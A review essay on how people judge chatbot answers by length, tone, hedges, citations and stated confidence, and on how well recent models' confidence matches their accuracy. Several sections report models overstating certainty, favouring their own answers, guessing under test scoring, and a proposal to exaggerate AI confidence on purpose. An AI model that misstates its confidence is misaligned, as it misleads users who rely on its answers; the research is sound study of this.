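Records of real conversations fit the idea that people question answers more when they can see them fail. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed replies to chatbots in two large public collections. When a chatbot had made a claim or recommendation that could be checked, users asked for support or disputed it 28.7% of the time. Among longer conversations, the tenth with the most such replies included 14.0% of those that began with a request for technical help, 12.4% of those seeking information and 5.2% of those about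 writing. Something else about the topics could also explain these differences, and the records don't show whether users checked an answer elsewhere.

Users wait a long time to see how a long-range forecast turns out, and a single outcome is weak evidence of the forecast's quality. If a chatbot puts the chance of a price rise at 70% and the price falls, the forecast may still have been sound. A user would need to see the outcomes of dozens of forecasts to judge the chatbot's calibration, and by then a newer model would probably have replaced the one that made them.

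Personal advice is harder still to judge, because nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to a chatbot for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. Even among those with the most severe problems, the figure was 62%.

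The advice was rarely unsafe, but a randomized trial found that it brought no lasting improvement in well-being compared with talking about hobbies. Users would have had trouble seeing this from their own experience, because someone whose mood improved after following the advice could easily credit the chatbot, and someone whose mood got worse could blame the original problem.

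## How length, tone and citations affect belief in an answer

When users never learn whether an answer was right, they have to judge it by how it reads. People judge one another this way too, and psychologists studied the habit long before chatbots existed.

### Confidence in human speakers

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who had each estimated the chances that several stocks would rise. One adviser was fairly well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme estimates. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They thought this adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had made more correct forecasts. This preference follows the confidence heuristic, a rule by which people assume that a more confident adviser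 knows more and is right more often.

Trusting confident people works if they sound sure mainly when they have good evidence. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, tested this with tasks such as picking a suspect from nine photographs. In a pilot study, people with a good likeness of the suspect picked the right face 73% of the time, and were 71% confident when they did. People with a poor likeness nearly always picked a wrong face, and were 38% confident on average. In the main experiments, one member of each pair had better evidence and both had money at stake. The better-informed member tended to be more confident and to persuade the other. This happened both face to face and in typed messages, so written words are enough to convey confidence.

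An adviser's tone can help a listener judge whether an answer is right. Suppose an adviser is right 70% of the time, and sounds sure in 80% of the right answers but only 30% of the wrong ones. An answer that sounds sure then has an 86% chance of being right, or 0.56 ÷ (0.56 + 0.09), while one that sounds doubtful has a 40% chance. If the adviser instead sounded sure in 95% of both right and wrong answers, the chance would be 70% whatever the tone, so the tone would not help the listener judge the answer.

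People also stop favoring confident speakers when they see them make mistakes. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested this in two experiments in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. In the first, as Jarrett (2007) reports in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, 48 students read a court transcript in which a witness was either absolutely sure or uncertain. They found the sure witness more credible, but this reversed when the transcript showed that the witness had got a time wrong by an hour and a half. In the second, 103 people judged two witnesses to a car accident and switched their preference to the less confident one after learning that both had made a mistake.

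MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don’t)*, conclude that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy only until they have evidence of how well the two match. Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, explain that this makes sense because someone who sounds sure stakes their reputation on being right. If listeners punish misplaced confidence, speakers have a reason to sound sure only when they are, which gives listeners reason to believe them.

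### Why the rule may fail with a chatbot

A chatbot doesn't risk embarrassment when it gives a confident wrong answer, and the user may never find out it was wrong. Its developer's reputation depends on millions of answers, not any single one. Developers could train a model to sound sure only when it is likely to be right, but training can also have the opposite effect, because many models learn from people's choices between answers, and people tend to choose detailed, convincing ones.

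Other signs of knowledge are also less reliable when the advice comes from a chatbot. In Pulford and colleagues' experiments, people with strong evidence typically suggested an answer first, which may have helped them persuade their partners. A chatbot usually proposes an answer straight away, however weak its evidence. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research on how people generalize from one ability to another. People assume that a friend who is fussy about grammar also writes good sentences, and the researchers argue that people make similar guesses about what language models know. Someone who writes fluently about wheat harvests probably knows something about flour prices, but that inference is weaker for a model, which can write fluently about almost anything.

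Users may also penalize a chatbot less for being wrong because of how it conveys confidence. In experiments reported in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019), people judged potential colleagues and advisers who turned out to have performed badly. They rated those who had said they were confident lower than cautious ones. But they still rated those who had shown confidence only through their manner, such as their tone of voice, higher than cautious ones, because they could not tie that confidence to a particular claim. A chatbot seldom writes that it is certain. It sounds confident mostly because its prose is smooth and well organized, which is arguably closer to a confident manner than to an explicit statement of confidence.

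Vullioud and colleagues also found that when advice proved wrong, people lost less trust in an adviser they had followed for being competent than in one they had followed for sounding confident. Many people presumably consult a chatbot because they think it is knowledgeable, so they may lose less trust in it when it is wrong. This might help explain why most students in Jones and colleagues' first experiment still followed an adviser with a bad record. Both explanations are plausible but untested, because they extend experiments about people to machines.

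### What a model knows and what its readers believe

A chatbot's underlying model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. These probabilities often give some indication of which answers are doubtful, but users normally don't see them, and the chatbot's prose may sound equally sure throughout. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with how much people believed the answers.

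The researchers used three models that are now long out of date. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from high-school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen letter. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

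In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and its ordinary explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The table shows discrimination, which is how well estimates separate right answers from wrong ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Answers correct | Discrimination of the model's internal confidence | Discrimination of people's estimates |
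|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal confidence was therefore a fairly useful guide to their accuracy, but little of that information reached readers, a difference Steyvers and colleagues call the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap: people's estimates matched the models' accuracy much less well than the models' own confidence did, mainly because people overestimated the answers' accuracy.

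The calibration gap is partly due to how the researchers chose the questions. They spread the questions across levels of model confidence, which included more doubtful answers than users normally see, so people used to better answers would overestimate the model's accuracy. The choice of questions does less to explain the discrimination gap, because a reader who expects too much of a model can still tell which of its answers are more likely to be right. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not clearly better at this than others.

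### Longer explanations

The second experiment tested how wording and length affected another 179 people. The researchers had the models write each explanation as if they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure of the answer. Each version came in a long form, a short form and a bare form that gave no reasons. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words, the short ones 34 and the bare statements about nine.

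People believed long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare statements. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, a difference that could easily be chance. Both figures are low partly because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to whether the answer was right, so "I am sure" was no more common with right answers than with wrong ones.

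Arguments helped people slightly in Jones and colleagues' experiments, probably because careful reasoning can solve many of the puzzles used and an argument gives readers something to check. Few people can check an explanation of a professional exam question. A long answer may therefore help readers who know enough to find its flaws, while giving everyone else unwarranted confidence.

### Wording that matches the model's confidence

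People believed "I am sure" more than "I am somewhat sure", and both more than "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues therefore asked what would happen if a model's wording reflected its internal confidence. They kept only the ratings in which the two happened to match, such as those for a doubtfully worded explanation of an answer the model gave a low probability. Among these ratings, the calibration gap and the discrimination gap were both smaller than with ordinary explanations.

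This was a simulation based on existing ratings. No participant used a chatbot whose expressions of doubt were consistently meaningful, and people who did might learn to pay them more attention. Matching the wording also did not make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Across these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if people can find a better one, which in everyday life might mean looking it up or asking an expert.

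### Hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..."

Small changes in the phrase that introduces an answer can have a large effect on how often people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with a simulated trivia task. The table shows some of the results.

| Phrase before the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
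| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages move in steps of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be chance, but the difference between doubt and certainty is not. People also relied on "I would answer it's" about two-thirds of the time, although the phrase expresses little confidence either way. The task gave people almost nothing else to judge by, whereas in a real conversation they can also consider the explanation that follows a hedge.

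Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges in a more realistic setting in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*. Participants answered medical questions with the help of an AI search engine and could also check other sources. The experiment paired wrong answers with either first-person or impersonal expressions of doubt, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026). *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports that participants with the AI checked other sources less than those without it and were less accurate overall. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), by some of the researchers who ran the 2024 experiment, concludes from this and similar work that only some ways of expressing uncertainty improve reliance.

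A hedge can help only if it distinguishes one answer from another. A permanent notice that a chatbot can make mistakes applies equally to every answer, so it gives users no reason to doubt any particular one. Blanchard and colleagues' review found weak and mixed evidence for such warnings. In one study, a standard warning made no difference to whether medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail worked better, helping people catch errors in three kinds of task.

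When an answer shows uncertainty, people may also move on instead of checking it. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a large experiment on search engines, highlighting uncertain passages led people to click less and spend less time on the results. They may have sensibly discounted the answer, or they may have lost interest before finding a better one.

### Rhetorical style

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) compared eight styles of advice in *It Matters How You Say It*. Ninety-eight people judged whether 40 claims were true, rated their confidence and could then ask for advice before answering again. They asked for it 77% of the time. The researchers wrote the advice themselves, using evidence from Wikipedia, so the results don't depend on the quality of any model.

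Average accuracy rose from 56% before advice to 72% after it. Because 26 of the 40 claims were false, answering "false" every time would have scored 65%, so the result is more modest than it sounds. Stating the key fact directly and explaining step by step helped most. The step-by-step style raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points.

Deliberately absurd advice also helped, raising accuracy by about 18 points. For a claim that noble gases are odourless and hardly react, the advice described them as generous, high-class gases carrying "monatomic glasses". It also included the facts that they are odourless and show little reaction, so readers who ignored the jokes could still judge the claim. Advice that consisted of probing questions did not improve accuracy. People who wondered whether Phil Knight had founded the company ASICS were asked how Nike and ASICS were connected, which doesn't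 help someone who doesn't already know. The content of the advice probably mattered more than its style.

Confidence rose under all eight styles, including those that did not reliably improve accuracy. People most liked advice that surrounded the key fact with distracting context, though its accuracy gain of about ten points was not statistically significant. A company that chose its chatbot's style based on what users liked could therefore choose one that helps them less.

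Sabouri and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. They paired each style with its own set of five claims, so some of the differences between styles may come from the claims. The choice of claims is less likely to explain the rise in confidence, because it occurred with every set.

### Friendly and conversational chatbots

A chatbot's tone can also make false information more believable. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were testing a new AI health assistant. The assistant gave everyone false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, but it was more conversational with some people than with others. People found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

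Some participants also saw a warning icon, a button they had to click to check the answer, or an optional button to check it. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those with the optional button clicked it, and they may have been more doubtful to begin with. Because the experiment used only false answers, it can't show whether checking made people better at telling true from false or just more suspicious.

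Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. Each person saw a chatbot's answers, three right and three wrong. Half of the design used a warm chatbot and half a neutral one. Participants could search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

People agreed with a warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with a neutral one's. Some people checked every answer and others checked none. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, rather than on the answer itself.

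Participants who checked answers with another AI tended to be more accurate, though they may also have differed in other ways from those who didn't. Those who used ordinary web search were not more accurate, possibly because the questions were unusually hard to look up. One was about which country has the most forest per person, and its correct answer changed soon after the experiment. Participants also had little reason to search for long, since they received £0.10 for each question they answered.

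### Citations

Citations should make answers easier to check, but they can also reassure people who never check them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked GPT-4 ten questions of their choice in March 2024 and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, some saw one and others five. The citations were either web pages a search engine had found for the answer or pages taken at random from other participants' questions.

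In a study by Ding and colleagues, people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and one citation raised trust as much as five. Even random citations increased trust, though by less than relevant ones. Each citation appeared as a bare number that showed its web address only when someone hovered over it, so people who didn't hover could not have known whether the citation was relevant.

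Few people checked the citations. They hovered over one for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10%, and 58% of the people who saw citations never hovered over any. Hovering is also a weak check, since it shows a page's address but not its contents. People who hovered reported lower trust, perhaps because they found a bad citation or because they already doubted the answer. The experiment didn't measure whether the answers were right, so some of the extra trust may have been deserved.

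A link can look relevant without supporting the claim it is attached to. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation which found that AI search engines' answers often contained inaccurate sources and unsupported statements, and a case in which ChatGPT invented sources on a medical topic. Both concern older systems, and chatbots that search the web before answering should invent fewer sources. But the real pages they cite can still contradict the claim or be unrelated to it.

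### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment is the best test of how these features affect what people do. The researchers first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. The participants looked for sources and took contradictions as a sign that an answer was unreliable. The researchers then had 308 people answer difficult questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. They prepared Theta's answers with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity, and varied whether each answer was correct, included an explanation, and linked to sources.

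Explanations made people more likely to follow both right and wrong answers. Sources made people more likely to follow right answers, though less so than explanations did, and less likely to follow wrong ones, so they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that explanations make an answer feel complete and sources make it easier to check.

Both features raised people's confidence in their final answer and made them less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. So sources can raise confidence, as in Ding and colleagues' experiment, and still reduce over-reliance. Theta's links came from an AI system's real answers to difficult questions, so people could follow one to find out whether an answer was right, which the random links in Ding and colleagues' experiment didn't allow.

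People also followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. However, only three of the 12 explanations of wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers hadn't assigned the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have been easier to get right for other reasons.

### Which cues track accuracy

A cue tracks accuracy if it appears more often, or less often, with right answers than with wrong ones. The table groups the cues by whether they track accuracy.

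| Cue | Effect on users | Does it track accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Longer explanation | More belief | No, when the answer stays the same |
| Warm or conversational style | More belief in wrong answers | No, since developers can apply it to every answer |
| Sure or doubtful wording | Large changes in belief | Only if it reflects the model's internal confidence |
| General warning about mistakes | Little or mixed | No, since it accompanies every answer |
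| Presence of a citation | More trust, even if it is irrelevant | Not reliably |
| Content of a relevant source | Better separation of right from wrong answers | Yes, if the user reads it |
| Contradiction in the explanation | Less reliance on wrong answers | Yes, but many wrong answers have none |

Most of the cues that users notice without effort don't track accuracy. An attentive reader may also notice that an explanation contradicts itself, which does suggest an error, but the absence of a contradiction is only weak evidence that the answer is right. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, a quarter of its wrong explanations contradict themselves and none of its right ones do. A user who reads a consistent explanation should then raise their estimate that the answer is right only from 80% to 84%.

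Users can look for contradictions more actively by asking the same question again in a new conversation. Models sometimes change their answers, and if two answers conflict, at least one is wrong, though a model can repeat the same mistake. Questioning the chatbot within the same conversation may be less effective. For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a version of GPT-4 and recorded 77 people working with it. Some of the people who relied on it most hesitated and asked a follow-up question, but still accepted the false information.

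## How users respond to a model's stated confidence

Users who can't judge an answer by its style can ask the chatbot to state its confidence. A bakery owner deciding whether to buy flour now should give more weight to a forecast made with 90% confidence than to one made with 55%, but only if the model's 90% forecasts are right more often than its 55% ones.

### Three ways to measure a model's confidence

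Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities it gives to pieces of text, as Steyvers and colleagues did. They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or in a word such as "high", or ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Most chatbot users can try only the last two methods.

The probabilities a model assigns to its text are hard to interpret when it reasons before it answers. If the reasoning on a multiple-choice question ends by naming C, the letter C is almost certain to come next, even if the reasoning was shaky. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* and based their main results on the confidence that models stated as numbers.

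Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, gives larger groups more weight:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers × |accuracy − average confidence|)

The table works through 100 hypothetical answers.

| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 14 (70%) | 10 points | 2.0 |
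| 80% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 95% | 50 | 45 (90%) | 5 points | 2.5 |
| All answers: 83.5% | 100 | 80 (80%) | | 7.5 |

The calibration error is 7.5 points, but average confidence exceeds accuracy by only 3.5 points because underconfidence in the 60% group offsets some of the overconfidence in the other groups. A model can therefore be badly calibrated without being overconfident on average.

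### How well calibrated recent models are

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Five were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering: OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The others were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%.

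The gap between confidence and accuracy depended on how hard the questions were. Models were overconfident on logic problems from the American law-school entrance test, where they answered 59% correctly. All but the smallest model were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them. Psychologists have long found this hard-easy effect in people. It appears whenever confidence changes less than accuracy as questions get harder, so the average overconfidence of nine points partly reflects the choice of questions.

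The researchers varied only the difficulty of the task. They gave the models a person's sex and a minimum age and asked them to predict the age at death. The models also stated the chance that their prediction would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, which the researchers could check against American life tables. Average confidence was 34.2% for the one-year range, where the true chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where the true chance was 92.0%. The table gives the results for six of the models over all four ranges.

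| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 2.5 points |
| o3 | 54.2% | 54.1% | 2.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | 6.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 8.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 18.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 26.7 points |

All six models predicted about equally well, and even perfect predictions would have scored only 56.8%. They differed mainly in their confidence, so a user can't infer good calibration from accurate answers. Claude Haiku 3 stated almost the same confidence no matter how narrow the range was. The correlation between stated confidence and the true chance averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six.

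The leading models of December 2026 are newer than all of these. If the hard-easy effect still holds, they may be underconfident on many everyday questions, which are now easy for them, and overconfident on questions at the limit of their ability.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested two more recent models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash, on 99 trivia questions. The models got 92% and 91% right. The table compares three measures of their confidence. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

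| Measure | Discrimination, Claude | Discrimination, DeepSeek | Calibration error, Claude | Calibration error, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number stated with the answer | 0.94 | 0.96 | 4.8 points | 2.9 points |
| Rating of the answer afterwards | 0.96 | 0.92 | 7.5 points | 13.3 points |
| Agreement with three new answers | 0.79 | 0.77 | 14.4 points | 6.4 points |

The stated numbers were surprisingly informative. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, people who read ordinary explanations from older models scored only about 0.6 on discrimination, the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The questions and models differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that asking for a number gives users information they would miss in the explanations.

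Agreement between repeated answers was a weaker guide to correctness because models sometimes repeat their mistakes. Claude repeated two of its eight wrong answers in all three new attempts, and DeepSeek repeated four of its nine. Getting the same answer again should therefore reassure a user only slightly.

A model's stated confidence also depends on how the user asks for it. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and reworded the request for a rating, for example by asking for the chance that the answer was wrong instead of right. The ratings moved by an average of 4 to 8 points, and for 4 to 9% of the answers, the rating crossed a cut-off of 80%.

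These results are imprecise because each model made so few mistakes, and errors in the answer key could have distorted them further. Meyer and colleagues checked every apparent mistake by hand and found that the key had marked three of Claude's right answers and four of DeepSeek's as wrong. A confident right answer that is marked wrong counts as a confident mistake, so studies that don't check their answer keys may exaggerate overconfidence.

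### Why models overrate their own answers

Some of the overconfidence comes from the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open models before and after this training (two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3). On a general knowledge test, the chatbot versions, used in the normal chat format, were about 5 points more accurate. But their average calibration error, based on text probabilities, was 22 points, compared with 6 before the training.

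Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a finding by Leng and colleagues (2025) as one likely reason chatbots sound overconfident. During training, a second model often scores the chatbot's answers, and these scoring models tend to give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are right.

The researchers then tested whether models favour their own answers. They showed each model a question with an answer, presented either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Average confidence was higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, by 16 points when measured by text probabilities, 18 when stated as a percentage and 27 when stated in words. For GPT-5.2, a more advanced model, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points.

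In the experiment, calibration improved when a chatbot's answers were presented as the user's own. This is surprising, because chatbots tend to agree with their users. It also suggests that users could check a chatbot's answer by pasting it into a new conversation as if it were their own and asking how likely it is to be right.

The size of the effect in ordinary use is uncertain. In the main test, the researchers made each model rate all four options as if it had chosen each one, so most of its "own" answers were ones it would not have given. But the effect also appeared on mathematics problems and on questions without options. Only one of the four options could be right, so a model's ratings should have added up to 100%. Depending on the method, the totals averaged 198 to 315% for the model's own answers and 135 to 243% for the user's.

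### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues (2025) blame hallucinations (confident false statements) partly on how developers test models. Many tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 questions with four options. One answers "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses and scores 77.5 on average, but gives 22.5 wrong answers. Developers who choose models by such scores will favour the one that guesses.

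A test can remove this incentive by deducting points for mistakes. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs k points and p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is:

p − k(1 − p)

Answering raises the expected score only when p, the chance of being right, is above k ÷ (k + 1), where k is the penalty for a wrong answer. A penalty of one point makes answering worthwhile above 50%, as in the paid film quizzes, and a penalty of three points raises the threshold to 75%. Discouraging guesses also loses some correct answers. In the example, the cautious model makes 22.5 fewer mistakes but gives 7.5 fewer correct answers.

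Training has made models' stated confidence more accurate. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues (2022), who trained a model to state probabilities that tracked its accuracy well. Meyer and colleagues describe later work on training models to attach a confidence score to each statement in a long answer.

Better calibration scores don't necessarily mean fewer mistakes. A model could correctly estimate that its guesses have a 25% chance of being right and still present them as answers. Meyer and colleagues also cite a proof by Kalai and Vempala (2024) that, under certain assumptions, even a calibrated language model must give some probability to false claims.

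In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision of the company's public description of how its models should behave. Under the revised version, models should be truthful about their uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Measurements like those above are needed to show how far the models meet this goal.

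### Labels of high and low confidence

Even a good confidence signal helps only if people use it well. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five options. They answered each puzzle, saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and answered again. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on ten of the puzzles. People in an earlier pilot had solved about 26% of the puzzles without help.

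The confidence label was well calibrated on eight puzzles, with high confidence in right advice or low confidence in wrong advice. It was miscalibrated on seven, with high confidence in wrong advice or low confidence in right advice. The other five had a medium label. Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label was well calibrated and by 2 points when it was miscalibrated.

When wrong advice was labelled high confidence, more people gave up a right answer, though most still kept it. Labelling right advice low confidence had a stronger effect. Most people who had started with a wrong answer rejected the correct advice when it was labelled low confidence, but most accepted it when it was labelled high confidence. Underconfidence was therefore at least as serious a problem as overconfidence in this experiment.

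The high and low confidence labels were right eight times and wrong seven times, so they carried almost no information overall. Participants, who were not told this, used the labels. They also rated advice as more useful when it came with high confidence (2.48 on a four-point scale) than with low confidence (1.87). Calibration affected the ratings much less (2.21 compared with 2.09).

The gap between 20 and 2 points probably doesn't precisely measure the value of good labels. Each puzzle always came with the same advice and label, so differences between the puzzles may explain some of the gap. All the advice in the experiment was labelled, so the results can't show whether the labels were better than no label. Labels that express more confidence in worse advice are also more misleading than ordinary overconfidence, in which a higher figure still means a better chance of being right.

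### Learning to correct the figure

If a model's confidence is always too high by a similar amount, users could learn to adjust for it. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people over 50 rounds. In each round, people watched coloured dots move for one second. They then saw an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots, with its confidence as a percentage, and judged whether the claim was right. They learned the answer immediately and earned a cent for each correct judgement. Each colour actually had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue.

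The AI was right half the time. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an AI with one of four confidence patterns, including a reversed one in which higher confidence meant a lower chance of being right.

| AI's confidence | When people should have trusted it | Correct judgements, first ten rounds | Correct judgements, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Above 50% | 62% | 86% |
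| Overconfident | Above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Below 50% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people had learned to correct for over- and underconfidence about as well as they had learned to use the standard pattern. The reversed pattern was much harder. About 44% of the people who saw it never learned it by the researchers' standard, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Most of those who failed seem to have ended up ignoring the AI's confidence instead of reversing it.

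Li and Steyvers modelled what people learned with a formula based on log odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

log odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log odds of stated confidence

Here b is a person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. A stated confidence of 50% has log odds of 0, so b alone determines how people interpret it. At the start, b averaged 0.6, so people took 50% confidence to mean a 65% chance that the AI was right. After 50 rounds with the overconfident AI, b had fallen to −1.9, and they took 50% confidence to mean a 13% chance.

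In the model, b changes after each round by a learning rate multiplied by the difference between the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if wrong) and the accuracy the person expected. With the overconfident AI, the learning rate was 0.46 after a wrong claim and 0.29 after a right one. If someone thought a claim was 80% likely to be right and it was wrong, b would fall by about 0.37, which would lower their trust in a stated confidence of 50% from 65% to about 56%.

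The task was much easier than learning to judge a chatbot's confidence. The AI's confidence separated right claims from wrong ones so well that people could have reached 97% accuracy by using it perfectly, and they got feedback within seconds. The same correction also worked throughout the task. With a chatbot, because of the hard-easy effect (underconfidence on easy questions and overconfidence on hard ones), someone who learns to add a few points to its confidence on easy questions may judge hard ones less accurately by doing the same.

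### The cost of a warning

Without feedback, people rarely notice that an AI's confidence is too high or too low. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people identify whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People answered, saw a simulated AI's answer and percentage confidence, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Each person did ten practice tasks and then 30 that counted.

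A second experiment, with another 126 people, added help during the practice tasks. The researchers told people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on every task and on the AI's overall accuracy.

| AI's average confidence | Help | Noticed the miscalibration | Adopted the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (overconfident) | No | 26% | 70% | 7.2 points |
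| 80% (overconfident) | Yes | 74% | 46% | 8.0 points |
| 70% (well calibrated) | No | | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 70% (well calibrated) | Yes | | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 60% (underconfident) | No | 29% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 60% (underconfident) | Yes | 76% | 45% | 7.0 points |

Without help, people over-relied on the overconfident AI and under-relied on the underconfident one. When the AI's stated confidence was only ten points too high or too low, people lost about 40% of the benefit they got from a well-calibrated AI.

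Good calibration let people outperform the AI. People without AI got 65% of such photographs right. If the participants' first answers were equally accurate, a gain of 12 points brought them to about 77%, well above the 70% they would have got by copying the AI's answers.

The warning and feedback helped most people recognize the miscalibration, but improved their accuracy little or not at all. With the overconfident AI, over-reliance fell and under-reliance rose. People lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its confidence scores, although the answers were as accurate as those of the well-calibrated AI. Ideally, they would have taken about ten points off each confidence score and otherwise used the advice as before.

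The wording of the warning may have encouraged this. It gave the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Ten practice tasks were also too few for people to work out the right correction themselves, since a well-calibrated AI with 80% confidence in each answer would get seven or fewer right about a third of the time. A more precise warning and longer practice might work better. The experiment can't separate the effects of the warning and the feedback, because people received both.

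Some researchers have suggested exaggerating an AI's confidence on purpose. Fregosi and colleagues cite Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), who found that this sometimes made people more accurate. Exaggeration could help when people give good advice too little weight. But in the photograph experiment, exaggerating the AI's confidence by ten points reduced the gain in accuracy, and people who discovered the exaggeration might also stop trusting the advice.

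### Whether a precise number invites too much trust

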